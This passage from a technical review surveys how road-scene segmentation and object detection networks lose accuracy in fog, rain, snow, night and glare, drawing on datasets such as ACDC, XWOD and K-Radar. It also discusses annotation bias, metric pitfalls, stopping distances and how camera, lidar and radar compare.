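The researchers also chose the images for complexity and variety, so they are not a random sample of driving. The 1,000 fog images come from a limited number of drives, and images from one drive share much the same fog and the same kind of street. They therefore provide less information about fog in general than 1,000 images from 1,000 different mornings would, and very little about roads outside Switzerland.

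### Datasets for detection and for several sensors

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that real test sets for bad weather are still fairly small. Its examples include Foggy Driving, which has 101 images, and DAWN, which has about 1,000 traffic photographs from the web in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. The largest recent addition is XWOD, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled from online platforms such as YouTube and from dashcam video. It has 10,010 images with 42,924 bounding boxes. The table gives the number of labelled images per condition.

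| Dataset | Labels | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | pixels and boxes | 1,000 | 1,006 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dark Zurich | pixels | – | 201 | – | – |
| BDD100K, segmentation part | pixels | 23 | 345 | 213 | 765 |
| Foggy Driving | pixels | 101 | – | – | – |
| DAWN | boxes | 300 | – | 200 | 204 |
| XWOD | boxes | 306 | – | 665 | 1,203 |

These figures greatly understate BDD100K's usefulness for detection, because about 40% of its separate detection set shows night scenes. Researchers can use it to measure how well a detector finds cars in the dark, but it has too few foggy scenes to support any conclusion about fog.

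Floods, tornadoes and wildfires account for 73% of XWOD's images, and no earlier detection benchmark of real images covers them. XWOD has fewer images of ordinary bad weather. About a fifth of its images are for testing, and only about 60 of those show fog. The mix of objects also varies with the weather. People make up 32% of the labelled boxes in floods but 6% in snow, and only one of the 5,599 boxes in snow marks a bicycle. Comparing XWOD's average scores for floods and snow therefore compares different objects as well as different weather.

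Other datasets record several sensors at once, so researchers can test whether radar or lidar can make up for a blinded camera. Seeing Through Fog combines a colour camera with lidar, radar and a near-infrared camera. Chen and colleagues consider it complementary to XWOD because it is meant for combining sensors and locating objects in three dimensions. K-Radar has about 35,000 frames from a camera, a lidar and a radar that also measures height.

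*DinoRADE* (2026), a study of combining radar with camera images, reports about 4,900 K-Radar frames with a fully obscured camera image and another 4,800 with a heavily obscured one. K-Radar's standard categories, such as "fog" or "heavy snow", don't separate these frames from those in which the camera is useful. *RAF* (2026) therefore sorts the 58 recordings by what the camera shows. Of the recordings, 21 have an unobstructed view, 9 show no objects, and 28 have both obscured and visible regions. These categories are better for measuring what the camera contributes, but they don't separate fog from snow.

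### Objects missing from the labels

Annotators overlook objects even in good weather. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that a check of all 500 images in the Cityscapes validation set found missing boxes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) lists insufficient or inconsistent labels among the recurring weaknesses of the 78 datasets surveyed.

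In bad weather, annotators miss the objects that are hardest to see, often on purpose. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to leave out heavily obscured silhouettes. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) labelled 750 images by hand and included only objects that a person could identify and that measured more than 20 by 20 pixels. Such rules prevent wrong labels, but they make detectors look better than they are. If annotators can see only 70 of 100 people standing in fog, and a detector finds 60 of those 70 and none of the other 30, its reported recall is 86% but its real recall is 60%.

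The same rules can make a better detector look worse. Suppose a second detector finds the same 60 people and also 15 of the 30 whom the annotators missed. Its reported recall is still 86%, but the 15 extra boxes match no label and count as false positives. If neither detector draws any other boxes, the second has a reported precision of 80% and the first has 100%.

In *CADENet*, Khairy and Elias (2026) raise this objection to DAWN, whose annotators worked from the degraded images. In the paper's experiment, a detector found 101 more of the labelled objects after the images' contrast was improved, but it also produced 199 more false positives. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.7020 to 0.7015. At least one of the added false positives, in a hazy image, was a real vehicle that had no label. It is unknown how many of the other 198 were real, because separating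 real objects from processing artefacts would have required new labels. The experiment therefore shows that the bias exists but not how large it is.

Khairy and Elias prefer recall as the main measure, since an unlabelled object can't lower it. But a detector can raise its recall by drawing more boxes, and recall on labelled objects still ignores people the annotators couldn't see. They count 600 fog images from DAWN in their main test but 300 in another, so some images may have entered the main result twice.

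ACDC reduces the bias because its boxes come from the second labelling pass, in which annotators had the video. Labelling a clean image and copying the boxes to a degraded version of it reduces the bias further. *Learning from Failure* (2026) did this for 1,000 test images with rain, haze or snow. But this method needs two images that differ only in the weather. Traffic on a real street moves before the rain stops, so the weather in such pairs is usually artificial. The method also penalises detectors for missing objects that left no trace in the degraded image.

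Simulation has similar advantages and limits. Panwar and colleagues rendered the same scenes, with identical traffic, in clear air and in three densities of fog. The labels still needed checking, because the software that draws the boxes requires at least five lidar points on an object. The researchers compared the boxes in 8,096 images with the simulator's record of which pixels belong to vehicles, and found that vehicles filled only 58% of the median box. Some of the remaining area is unavoidable, since an upright rectangle around a car at an angle always includes some background.

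Invalid masks let a dataset include hidden objects without requiring a model to identify what the image doesn't show, but so far ACDC applies them only to pixel labels. It scores bounding boxes with ordinary average precision, which gives a detector no credit for flagging that part of the road isn't visible.

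## Measured losses in road-scene segmentation

Sakaridis and colleagues published ACDC in 2021 and used it to test five segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes, which contains daytime scenes without heavy rain or snow. DeepLabv3+ scored 45.7% mIoU in fog, 25.0% at night, 50.0% in rain, 42.0% in snow and 41.6% across all the test images. The same network scored 70.0% when trained on ACDC's labels.

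HRNet, a newer network, lost even more, scoring 80.4% on Cityscapes but only 35.3% on ACDC. Training on ACDC labels raised its ACDC score to 75.0%, recovering about 40 of the 45 lost points. Most of the necessary information must therefore be in the images, and the network had not learned to use it. But this training also adapted HRNet to Swiss streets and a different camera, so the 45 points don't measure the effect of weather alone.

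### Rankings on clear images

The table gives the mIoU of four networks on all the ACDC test images, first after training on Cityscapes and then after training on ACDC.

| Network | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefineNet | 43.7 | 65.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 41.6 | 70.0 |
| DeepLabv2 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| HRNet | 35.3 | 75.0 |

HRNet ranks last in the first column and first in the second. Sakaridis and colleagues note in their supplement that DeepLabv2 scored 65.1% on Cityscapes. That is about 15 points less than HRNet, yet DeepLabv2 did better on ACDC. A developer who chose between the two by their Cityscapes scores would have picked the worse one for bad weather.

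Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that HRNet was flexible enough to overfit, learning peculiarities of the Cityscapes images that don't hold elsewhere. They trained it on both datasets at once, and it scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC. One network can evidently handle both, and adding the images of bad weather didn't reduce its accuracy in good weather. The result fits the overfitting explanation but doesn't prove it, because any large set of extra street images might have had a similar effect.

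### Networks tested in 2025 and 2026

Small networks without adaptation still score about as badly on ACDC as the networks of 2021. *Semantic Prism* (2026) tests several Cityscapes-trained networks on the 406 ACDC validation images. SegFormer-B0, a small transformer network, scores 46.5%, and the paper's own method scores 46.9%.

Large networks do far better. In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) trained each of five networks on Cityscapes three times and averaged the validation scores. The last column also includes night images.

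| Network | Fog | Rain | Snow | All ACDC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLabv3+ | 39.2 | 33.3 | 24.2 | 23.6 |
| UPerNet | 45.4 | 35.4 | 26.9 | 25.7 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 63.7 | 45.5 | 46.9 | 41.1 |
| Mask2Former | 64.7 | 49.9 | 48.2 | 42.1 |
| InternImage-H | 84.1 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 72.0 |

The best results on the test images are higher still, and come from two methods that build on large pretrained networks and use no ACDC images for training. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) cites 77.6% for REIN and 77.9% for VLTSeg. Both beat HRNet trained on ACDC labels, as well as the 72.9% that *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports for a network adapted with unlabelled ACDC images.

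Scores for supervised networks have risen much less since 2021. The highest that Leta and colleagues list is 78.4%, 3.4 points above HRNet's. In 2021, supervised networks scored 17 to 40 points higher than unadapted ones, but the best of each kind now score almost the same.

REIN and VLTSeg each need a network with about 300 million parameters, which is too large for some cars. Leta and colleagues' largest model, meant for small on-board computers, has 39.5 million, and a network of that size still benefits greatly from labelled images of bad weather. After training on ACDC labels, the model scores 75.1% on the test set, with 74.0% in fog, 64.6% at night, 78.6% in rain and 77.2% in snow.

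DeepLabv3+ did worst at night in Stracke and colleagues' tests. It scored 66.7% on Cityscapes, but 8.0% on ACDC's night images and 7.6% on Dark Zurich, where it labelled 30% of the pixels correctly. Even guessing labels without looking at the image scores roughly 10% on Cityscapes.

To find out how much of this came from brightness and colour, Stracke and colleagues converted the images to local contrast before training. The luminance version of their method averages the three colour channels, blurs the result several times and subtracts the average of the blurred copies from the unblurred image. Even surfaces come out close to zero whether they were bright or dark, while edges remain. Training DeepLabv3+ on these images raised its night score from 8.0% to 19.8% and barely changed its Cityscapes score, so part of the failure came from relying on brightness and colours that change at night.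 But the conversion does not help every model, since it lowered InternImage's overall ACDC score from 72.0% to 67.9%.

Scores for the same architecture also differ a lot between papers. DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes scores 25.0% at night in the ACDC paper and 8.0% in Stracke and colleagues' tests. For DeepLabv2, the ACDC paper reports 38.0% over all conditions, but *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) reports 28.8%, with 0.0% for buses. An unadapted SegFormer scores 64.3% in rain in *Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross-Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), almost 19 points more than the small version that Stracke and colleagues trained. Network size, training settings and the choice of validation or test images can all contribute to these differences. A 30-point loss in fog therefore applies only to the trained network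 that was tested, and a method that starts from a weak baseline can more easily show a large improvement.

### Errors by class

Sakaridis and colleagues also trained four copies of DeepLabv3+, each on labelled images of one condition, and tested each copy in that condition. The remaining errors show what is difficult even for a network trained on that condition. The table gives the IoU for some of the 19 classes.

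| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 93.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| Pavement | 77.4 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Building | 88.8 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 90.1 |
| Vegetation | 87.7 | 76.1 | 94.2 | 92.0 |
| Sky | 98.2 | 84.2 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| Traffic sign | 71.7 | 54.4 | 75.9 | 74.5 |
| Person | 53.5 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| Bicycle | 40.1 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 69.4 |
| Truck | 69.3 | 8.3 | 67.7 | 61.7 |

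Road and pavement both have their lowest scores in snow, which hides the kerb between them. The loss looks small for the road because most of its area is far from any edge. But the errors are probably concentrated along the boundary, which limits how far a car can pull over.

Segmentation accuracy for people and bicycles is lowest in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this to distant people covering few pixels and fog removing most of the contrast in those pixels. Accuracy for people is highest in snow, perhaps because dark figures stand out against a white street.

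Buildings, vegetation, signs and sky score lowest at night. By day the sky is almost always brighter than the trees and roofs in front of it, but at night an unlit tree and the sky behind it can both be black.

The 8.3% score for trucks at night shows how much one class can affect mIoU. If trucks scored about 66%, their average in the other three conditions, the night mIoU would rise from 59.2% to about 62%. Trucks, one of 19 classes, therefore account for about a quarter of the gap between night and snow. Their score may be low simply because the night images contain few trucks.

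Networks that have never trained on bad weather also fail on things that are easy to learn. DeepLabv2 trained on Cityscapes had an IoU of 44.2% for sky on ACDC. Training on 100 labelled ACDC images raised this to 87.7%, and raised the score for pavement from 26.2% to 54.8%. The score for people barely changed, from 43.1% to 42.5%, but reached 51.1% with all 1,600 training images. RefineNet improved more on people with the same 1,600 images, from 42.1% to 65.2%. So a few labelled images can teach a network what a dark or foggy sky looks like, but finding people takes many more images and a better network.

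### Training in one condition and testing in another

Sakaridis and colleagues then tested each of the four specialists in all four conditions. The first row of the table gives the results for the network trained on Cityscapes.

| Trained on | Tested in fog | In rain | In snow | At night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 25.0 |
| Fog | 68.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 40.7 |
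| Rain | 65.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 | 46.0 |
| Snow | 59.2 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 38.0 |
| Night | 58.5 | 55.6 | 49.6 | 59.2 |

The night specialist scores 50% to 59% in the other conditions, while the other specialists score 38% to 46% at night. Sakaridis and colleagues take this to mean that what a network learns at night carries over to other conditions better than what it learns in those conditions carries over to night.

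Training at night may seem to have an advantage only because night images are harder for every network. Even the night specialist scores only 59.2% on them. A fairer comparison measures how far each network falls below the specialist for the condition being tested. The night specialist falls short by 10.2 points in fog, 17.9 in rain and 20.9 in snow, an average of 16.3. At night, the fog, rain and snow specialists fall short by 18.5, 13.2 and 21.2 points, an average of 17.6, so by this measure training at night has almost no advantage.

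The night specialist also has the lowest score of the four specialists in daytime fog, rain and snow. Among specialists tested on a condition they weren't trained on, the rain specialist scores highest in fog, at night and in snow. Going by this one network, rain is the best choice for a developer who can label only one condition.

### One network for all conditions

A network trained on all four conditions at once usually outperforms networks trained on a single condition, even when tested on that condition. HRNet gained 3.9 points in fog, 2.1 at night, 5.0 in rain and 6.1 in snow. DeepLabv3+ gained less than two points each in fog, at night and in rain, and lost 0.9 in snow. Leta and colleagues found the same pattern with small networks on the validation images, with a gain of up to 12 points at night.

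Sakaridis and colleagues also combined the four specialists into one system that always used the right specialist for each image. With HRNet, this system scored 70.9% on the whole test set, against 75.0% for the single network. The combined system would do worse in a real car, because it would have to identify the condition itself and would sometimes get it wrong.

The likely reason is that the joint network learned from 1,600 images and each specialist from only 400. Much of what a network learns from these images applies in any weather, such as the outline of a bus or the fact that pavements run alongside roads. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that the networks have enough capacity to learn all four conditions without one interfering with another.

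The experiment does not show whether variety matters in itself. ACDC has only 400 training images per condition, so nobody can use it to test whether a model trained on 1,600 foggy images would perform better in fog than one trained on the mixture.

### Separating weather from place and camera

In the cross-evaluation, the night specialist scored almost 13 points higher in fog than the Cityscapes-trained network. Its training images contained no fog, but they showed Swiss roads and were filmed with the same camera as the fog images. Unless training on night images also helps in fog, some of the drop from Cityscapes to ACDC must therefore come from the change of country and camera.

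Testing the Cityscapes-trained network on ACDC's clear images of the same routes as well directly controls for place and camera. Suppose the network scores 80% on Cityscapes, 65% on the clear ACDC images and 45% on the foggy ones. Place and camera would then account for 15 points of the loss and fog for 20.

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tests changes in weather on ACDC and changes in location on IDD, which comes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts. The IDD results show how well networks perform in a new location, but subtracting the loss on IDD from the loss on ACDC wouldn't isolate the effect of weather, because ACDC's Swiss roads differ from German ones in other ways.

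Two groups kept the place and camera constant by training on ACDC's own clear images. Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, trained three networks this way and tested them in each adverse condition. Shapiro and colleagues trained REIN this way, after it had already been trained on Cityscapes, and also tested it on clear images. The table's first three rows are from Schwonberg and colleagues and the last two are from Shapiro and colleagues. All are validation scores.

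| Network and training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101, clear | – | 65.2 | 51.9 | 52.8 | 32.4 |
| MiT-B5, clear | – | 70.9 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 36.4 |
| EVA02-L, clear | – | 81.4 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 59.0 |
| REIN, clear | 78.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 |
| REIN, all conditions | 78.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 |

Night is the hardest condition for every network, even on familiar roads. When trained on clear images, REIN loses 20.8 points at night. EVA02-L, another large network tested in a different laboratory, has almost the same night score. Clear against night is the cleanest comparison in ACDC, because the camera was outside the windscreen only for those two conditions.

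REIN's losses are much smaller in daytime weather. Compared with clear weather, it scores 1.6 points lower in snow, the same in rain and 4.9 points higher in fog. The higher score in fog probably comes from differences in what the images contain, not better visibility. Shapiro and colleagues found that the labelled objects in the clear images are smaller on average and more often belong to difficult classes. The traffic differed between the drives, and fog may also have hidden distant cars from the annotators.

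Rain and snow therefore affect segmentation more than these differences suggest, and the last row gives some idea of how much more. Adding labelled images of all the adverse conditions raised REIN's score by 3.7 points in rain, 5.6 in snow and 4.3 at night, but by only 0.3 in clear weather. More data alone would have helped in clear weather too, so the gains must come mostly from learning about the conditions. After that training, the night score is still 16.7 points below the clear-weather score. Missing information in the dark parts of the images probably explains much of this gap, though 400 night images may also be too few to learn from.

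Artificial fog is another control, because it changes nothing else about the scene. Leta and colleagues compare networks on the Cityscapes validation images with and without it. In the densest fog, with visibility of about 150 m, DeepLabv3+ loses 18 points, falling from 79.6% to 61.6%. Mask2Former loses 12.7 points, and DDRNet, a small and fast network, loses 21.7.

Sakaridis and colleagues' DeepLabv3+ scored 45.7% on ACDC's images of real fog, about 34 points below that clear-weather figure. If artificial fog exactly matched real fog of the same density, roughly half of that drop would come from differences in the place, the camera and the windscreen. This estimate is rough because the two teams trained their networks separately and nobody measured the visibility in ACDC's images.

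The lightest artificial fog, with a visibility of about 600 m, accounts for over 12 of the 18 points lost. In this fog, a car 50 m away keeps 78% of its contrast and would be easy for a person to see. So at least in thin fog, most of the loss comes from the scene's unfamiliar look, which a network can learn.

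## Measured losses in detecting vehicles and pedestrians

Night is the worst condition for detectors, as it is for segmenters, but detection scores depend even more on which objects the test images contain. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on other clear BDD100K images and, without adaptation, on ACDC. Three of the detectors belong to YOLO, a family of fast networks that find all objects in one pass. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which is based on a transformer. The table gives mAP in per cent at an overlap threshold of 0.5, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

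| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 60.8 | 42.5 | 46.1 | 25.6 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 31.6 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 27.8 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 10.4 |

Fog seems to do no harm, which is hard to believe. The foggy test images are less crowded, with about 4 labelled cars each compared with about 11 in the clear ones, and ACDC's annotators couldn't label cars that the fog hid completely. For people alone, YOLO11m's score fell in fog from 63.9% to 57.3%.

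The drop at night is partly an effect of averaging. Buses and trucks make up half of the mean, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Each of the YOLO detectors found 5 of the 22 trucks, and YOLO11m's score for trucks fell from 63.4% to 5.7%. YOLO11m lost 54% of its clear-weather score over all four classes, but only 27% over cars and people alone.

The rain column is less reliable than the others. Mahin and colleagues count 1,661 rainy images, but ACDC has only 1,000, so some of them must be something else or appear more than once.

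They also rank the detectors by how much of their clear-weather score they keep on average in bad weather. Faster R-CNN comes first with 80%, ahead of YOLO11m with 75%. Yet YOLO11m scores higher in every condition, so a developer who chose by this ratio would get the worse detector. DETR's poor result in clear weather suggests that the shared training settings didn't suit it.

### Pedestrians at night

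At the confidence threshold Mahin and colleagues used, YOLO11m found 55% of the labelled people in the clear images and 36% in the night images. The two sets of images come from different datasets, so the gap also reflects differences in camera and country.

EuroCity Persons, a pedestrian dataset from 31 European cities, contains both day and night scenes, which allows a cleaner comparison. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on it: a specialised pedestrian detector from the Pedestron collection and YOLO26x, a general one. Their metric, the log-average miss rate, is the geometric mean of the shares of pedestrians missed at nine settings, which allow between 0.01 and 1 false box per image. Lower is better. The "reasonable" group leaves out people who are very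 small or mostly hidden.

| Detector | Training images | Tested by | Reasonable | Small | Hidden | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestron | day | day | 4 | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| Pedestron | day | night | 11 | 17 | 31 | 20 |
| Pedestron | day, then night | night | 7 | 11 | 22 | 14 |
| YOLO26x | day | day | 4 | 11 | 22 | 15 |
| YOLO26x | day | night | 10 | 17 | 36 | 19 |
| YOLO26x | day, then night | night | 7 | 13 | 28 | 16 |

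At night, the overall miss rate for pedestrians rises by only 4 to 6 percentage points, but the rate for the easiest pedestrians, whom a driver would most expect the system to see, more than doubles. Further training on 4,000 labelled night images reverses about half of that increase. It also returns Pedestron's overall miss rate to its daytime value of 14%, but this doesn't prove that darkness no longer matters, because the streets contain different people at night.

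In other tests too, some loss remains even when the training images match the test condition. In *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), YOLOv8 has an mAP of 62.5% when trained and tested by day and 52.9% when trained and tested at night. Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, scores 63.9% by day and 49.8% at night. Snow causes a smaller loss, with YOLOv8 scoring 63.6% with matching training images and 57.9% without them.

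Traffic signs are an exception. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates a system on more than 2,500 hours of driving and reports that it missed 0.17% of signs at night, 0.67% by day and 0.72% in fog. Signs reflect headlight beams back towards the car, and less clutter is visible around them at night. ACDC's segmenters did worst on signs at night, but they had to label every pixel of a sign in a single image. A driving system gets many frames of a sign as the car approaches, whereas a pedestrian in a dark coat may step into the headlights only in the last few frames.

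### Glare and water on the windscreen

In *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary colour camera with a short-wave infrared camera, which records wavelengths just beyond visible light. From about 100,000 pairs of images, they used several detectors to pick out pairs in which the infrared image revealed more objects, then checked these by hand and kept 532. In the pairs with glare on the windscreen, the detector RF-DETR found 33% of the labelled objects in the colour images and 72% in the infrared ones. With water drops on the windscreen, it found 65% in colour and 80% in infrared.

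These numbers show how badly glare can affect a colour camera, not its typical effect, because the researchers chose images in which the infrared camera had done better. On 800 test images from sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy drives, RF-DETR found 76% of objects in colour and 73% in infrared. The researchers also followed one car through a tunnel for about 200 frames. The colour camera did better than the infrared camera at the entrance, lost the vehicles ahead when glare hit near the exit, and recovered outside.

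Flashing lights can cause a similar problem at night. For *PaniCar* (2025), researchers filmed a car with emergency lights on its roof from five metres away and ran four detectors on the video. In the dark, the detectors' confidence varied more widely when the lights were on, but with enough ambient light it stayed high. If confidence repeatedly crosses the detection threshold, the system intermittently loses the car ahead.

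### One pedestrian in measured rain and fog

The MuFoRa recordings, which Fadl and colleagues made in their test hall, include weather measurements, which road images rarely have. They placed a pedestrian dummy at distances from 5 to 50 m and sprayed rain at five rates from 20 to 100 mm per hour. The fog measurements cover visibilities of about 10, 30 and 100 m. They ran YOLO11x and DETR, both trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and counted a detection only if its confidence was at least 0.5. The table gives the confidence for the dummy in the hardest cases they list.

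| Condition | Distance | YOLO11x | DETR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | none | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | none | 0.87 |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 20 m | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 30 m | 10 m | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 10 m | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the dummy stands at the limit of visibility, with about 5% of its contrast left, and both detectors still find it. At close range, even very dense fog leaves enough contrast for a detector to find the dummy. YOLO11x fails in the far cases, where the dummy covers few pixels and heavy rain blurs them.

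Fadl and colleagues suspect that DETR does better because it relates every part of the image to every other part. But the two models' confidence values aren't on the same scale. DETR is more confident in every row, including the dry one, and YOLO11x only just passes the threshold at 40 m in rain of 80 mm per hour. At 50 m it may have produced the right box with a confidence of 0.45, in which case a lower threshold would recover the detection.

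The experiment used a single dummy and did not count false boxes, so it gives no curve of accuracy against visibility. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) gives such a curve for artificial fog and a different target, drones in the sky. It tests YOLOv5m trained only on clear images. The detector's mAP at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 95.6% in clear air to 81.9% at the lightest of ten fog levels, 50.3% at the third and 4.8% at the heaviest. Accuracy falls steeply at the start, so a test at one fog density is a poor guide to accuracy at the next density up. However, the fog levels are settings in a formula, not measured visibilities.

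### Lost range and lost braking time

Average precision (AP) pools objects at all distances, so it can hide a loss of range. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians, 85 of them within 40 m and 15 further away. One detector finds everyone within 40 m and no one beyond. Another misses 15 people scattered over all distances. If neither makes false detections, both have an AP of 85%. The second detector will often find a missed person a few frames later, but the first can't find a distant person until the car is within 40 m of them.

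The MuFoRa results can be used to estimate roughly how a shorter detection range affects whether a car can stop in time. YOLO11x detected the dummy at 50 m in the dry hall, but only at 40 m in rain of 80 mm per hour. The estimate assumes a car travelling at 70 km/h (19.4 m/s) on a wet road, a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², and half a second between detection and full braking.

- The car covers 9.7 m in that half second and needs another 19.4² / (2 × 5) ≈ 37.8 m to stop, 47.5 m in total.
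- If it detects the pedestrian at 50 m, it stops 2.5 m short.
- If it detects the pedestrian at 40 m, it has 30.3 m left for braking. Its speed on reaching the pedestrian is √(19.4² − 2 × 5 × 30.3) ≈ 8.7 metres per second, or about 31 km/h.

The lost 10 m correspond to half a second of driving and turn a near miss into a serious collision. At 50 km/h the car would stop in time in both cases. The real loss of range may be larger or smaller, because the dummy stood only at fixed distances of up to 50 m. Few drivers often meet a cloudburst of 80 mm per hour.

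### Raising the weather until a detector fails

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, look for the point of failure directly. They take a clear image x and apply a filter φ that adds artificial weather of strength i, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). They raise i in steps of 0.025 until the detector M no longer gives the same answer as on the clear image, meaning the same class in nearly the same place. That strength is the first failure coefficient:

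FFC(x, M) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) differs from M(x) }

The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the average, over all test images, of the strength at which a detector first fails. If a detector first fails at strengths of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 on three images, its AFFC is 70%.

The test used 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, and seven filters. The table gives the AFFC in per cent for the four detectors. The detector labelled Detectron2 comes from a software library of that name.

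| Filter | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 70.0 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Rain | 62.1 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Snow | 36.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| Shadow | 51.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 10.4 |
| Sun flare | 84.4 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Brightening | 100.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Darkening | 98.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Average | 71.9 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 39.6 |

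The darkening filter appears to be among the mildest conditions, although real night is the hardest in every comparison on ACDC. The filter dims a daytime photograph, which has little noise, no headlights and no deep shadows between street lamps, so doing well on it does not show that a detector can work at night. Under the snow filter, all four detectors' confidence dropped sharply at the first step and then rose again, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the filter itself.

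They suggest that Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous to rely on above a fog strength of 70%. That limit is too generous, because the 70% is an average with a standard deviation of 18 points, and the detector has already failed on many images well below it. They also acknowledge that fog strength has not yet been linked to visibility in metres. And because the method counts only the best-recognised object in each image, a detector can miss a distant pedestrian at a much lower fog strength and still pass because it recognises a large car nearby.

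If the same search used measured fog instead of a filter and counted every pedestrian, it would give a visibility below which the car shouldn't rely on the detector.

Pettersen and Zhu also used the measure to check whether training on artificial weather helps the Oxford Brookes racing team's YOLOv5s detector, which finds the cones along a track. The detector's AFFC was 83.9% before such training and 89.6% after a first round with all seven filters. Two versions with further training, one of them on real images of bad conditions, scored slightly below 89.6% but above the original. The score for sun flare improved most, from 65% to 92.5%. In snow, the original scored 72.4% and the best retrained version 69.7%.

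Pettersen and Zhu attribute the declines to overtraining and forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while it learns a new one. This is possible, but the evidence is weak because the declines are small, the later versions also received extra images of orange cones, and the snow filter is the least reliable of the seven.

### Cameras, lidar and radar on the same scenes

With K-Radar, researchers can compare sensors on the same traffic. *RADE-Net* (2026) lists results for detecting cars in three dimensions, where a detector must also get the distance and size right. The table gives the AP in per cent for four of the networks. The first two are versions of one network, without and with a camera.

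| Sensors | Network | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lidar | TED-S | 74.3 | 45.7 | 53.6 | 44.8 | 36.7 |
| Lidar and camera | TED-M | 77.2 | 47.4 | 54.3 | 45.2 | 36.3 |
| Radar | RTNH | 49.9 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| Radar and camera | DPFT | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 50.5 |

Lidar scores 24 points higher than radar in normal weather but 8 points lower in heavy snow. Adding a camera to the lidar network raises its score by 3 points in normal weather but doesn't improve it in heavy snow, when the lens is often covered.

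Comparisons along a row are less reliable because each kind of weather comes from different drives. Radar doesn't detect objects better in fog than in clear air, for instance, and *DinoRADE* attributes its good pedestrian scores in fog to simple scenes that resemble the training data.

A blinded camera can make a combined system worse. *RAF* adds a camera to networks that use lidar and radar, and groups the results by how much of the scene was visible to the camera. The scores are average precision (AP) for detecting cars in bird's-eye view, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

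| Network | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with camera and RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with camera and RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

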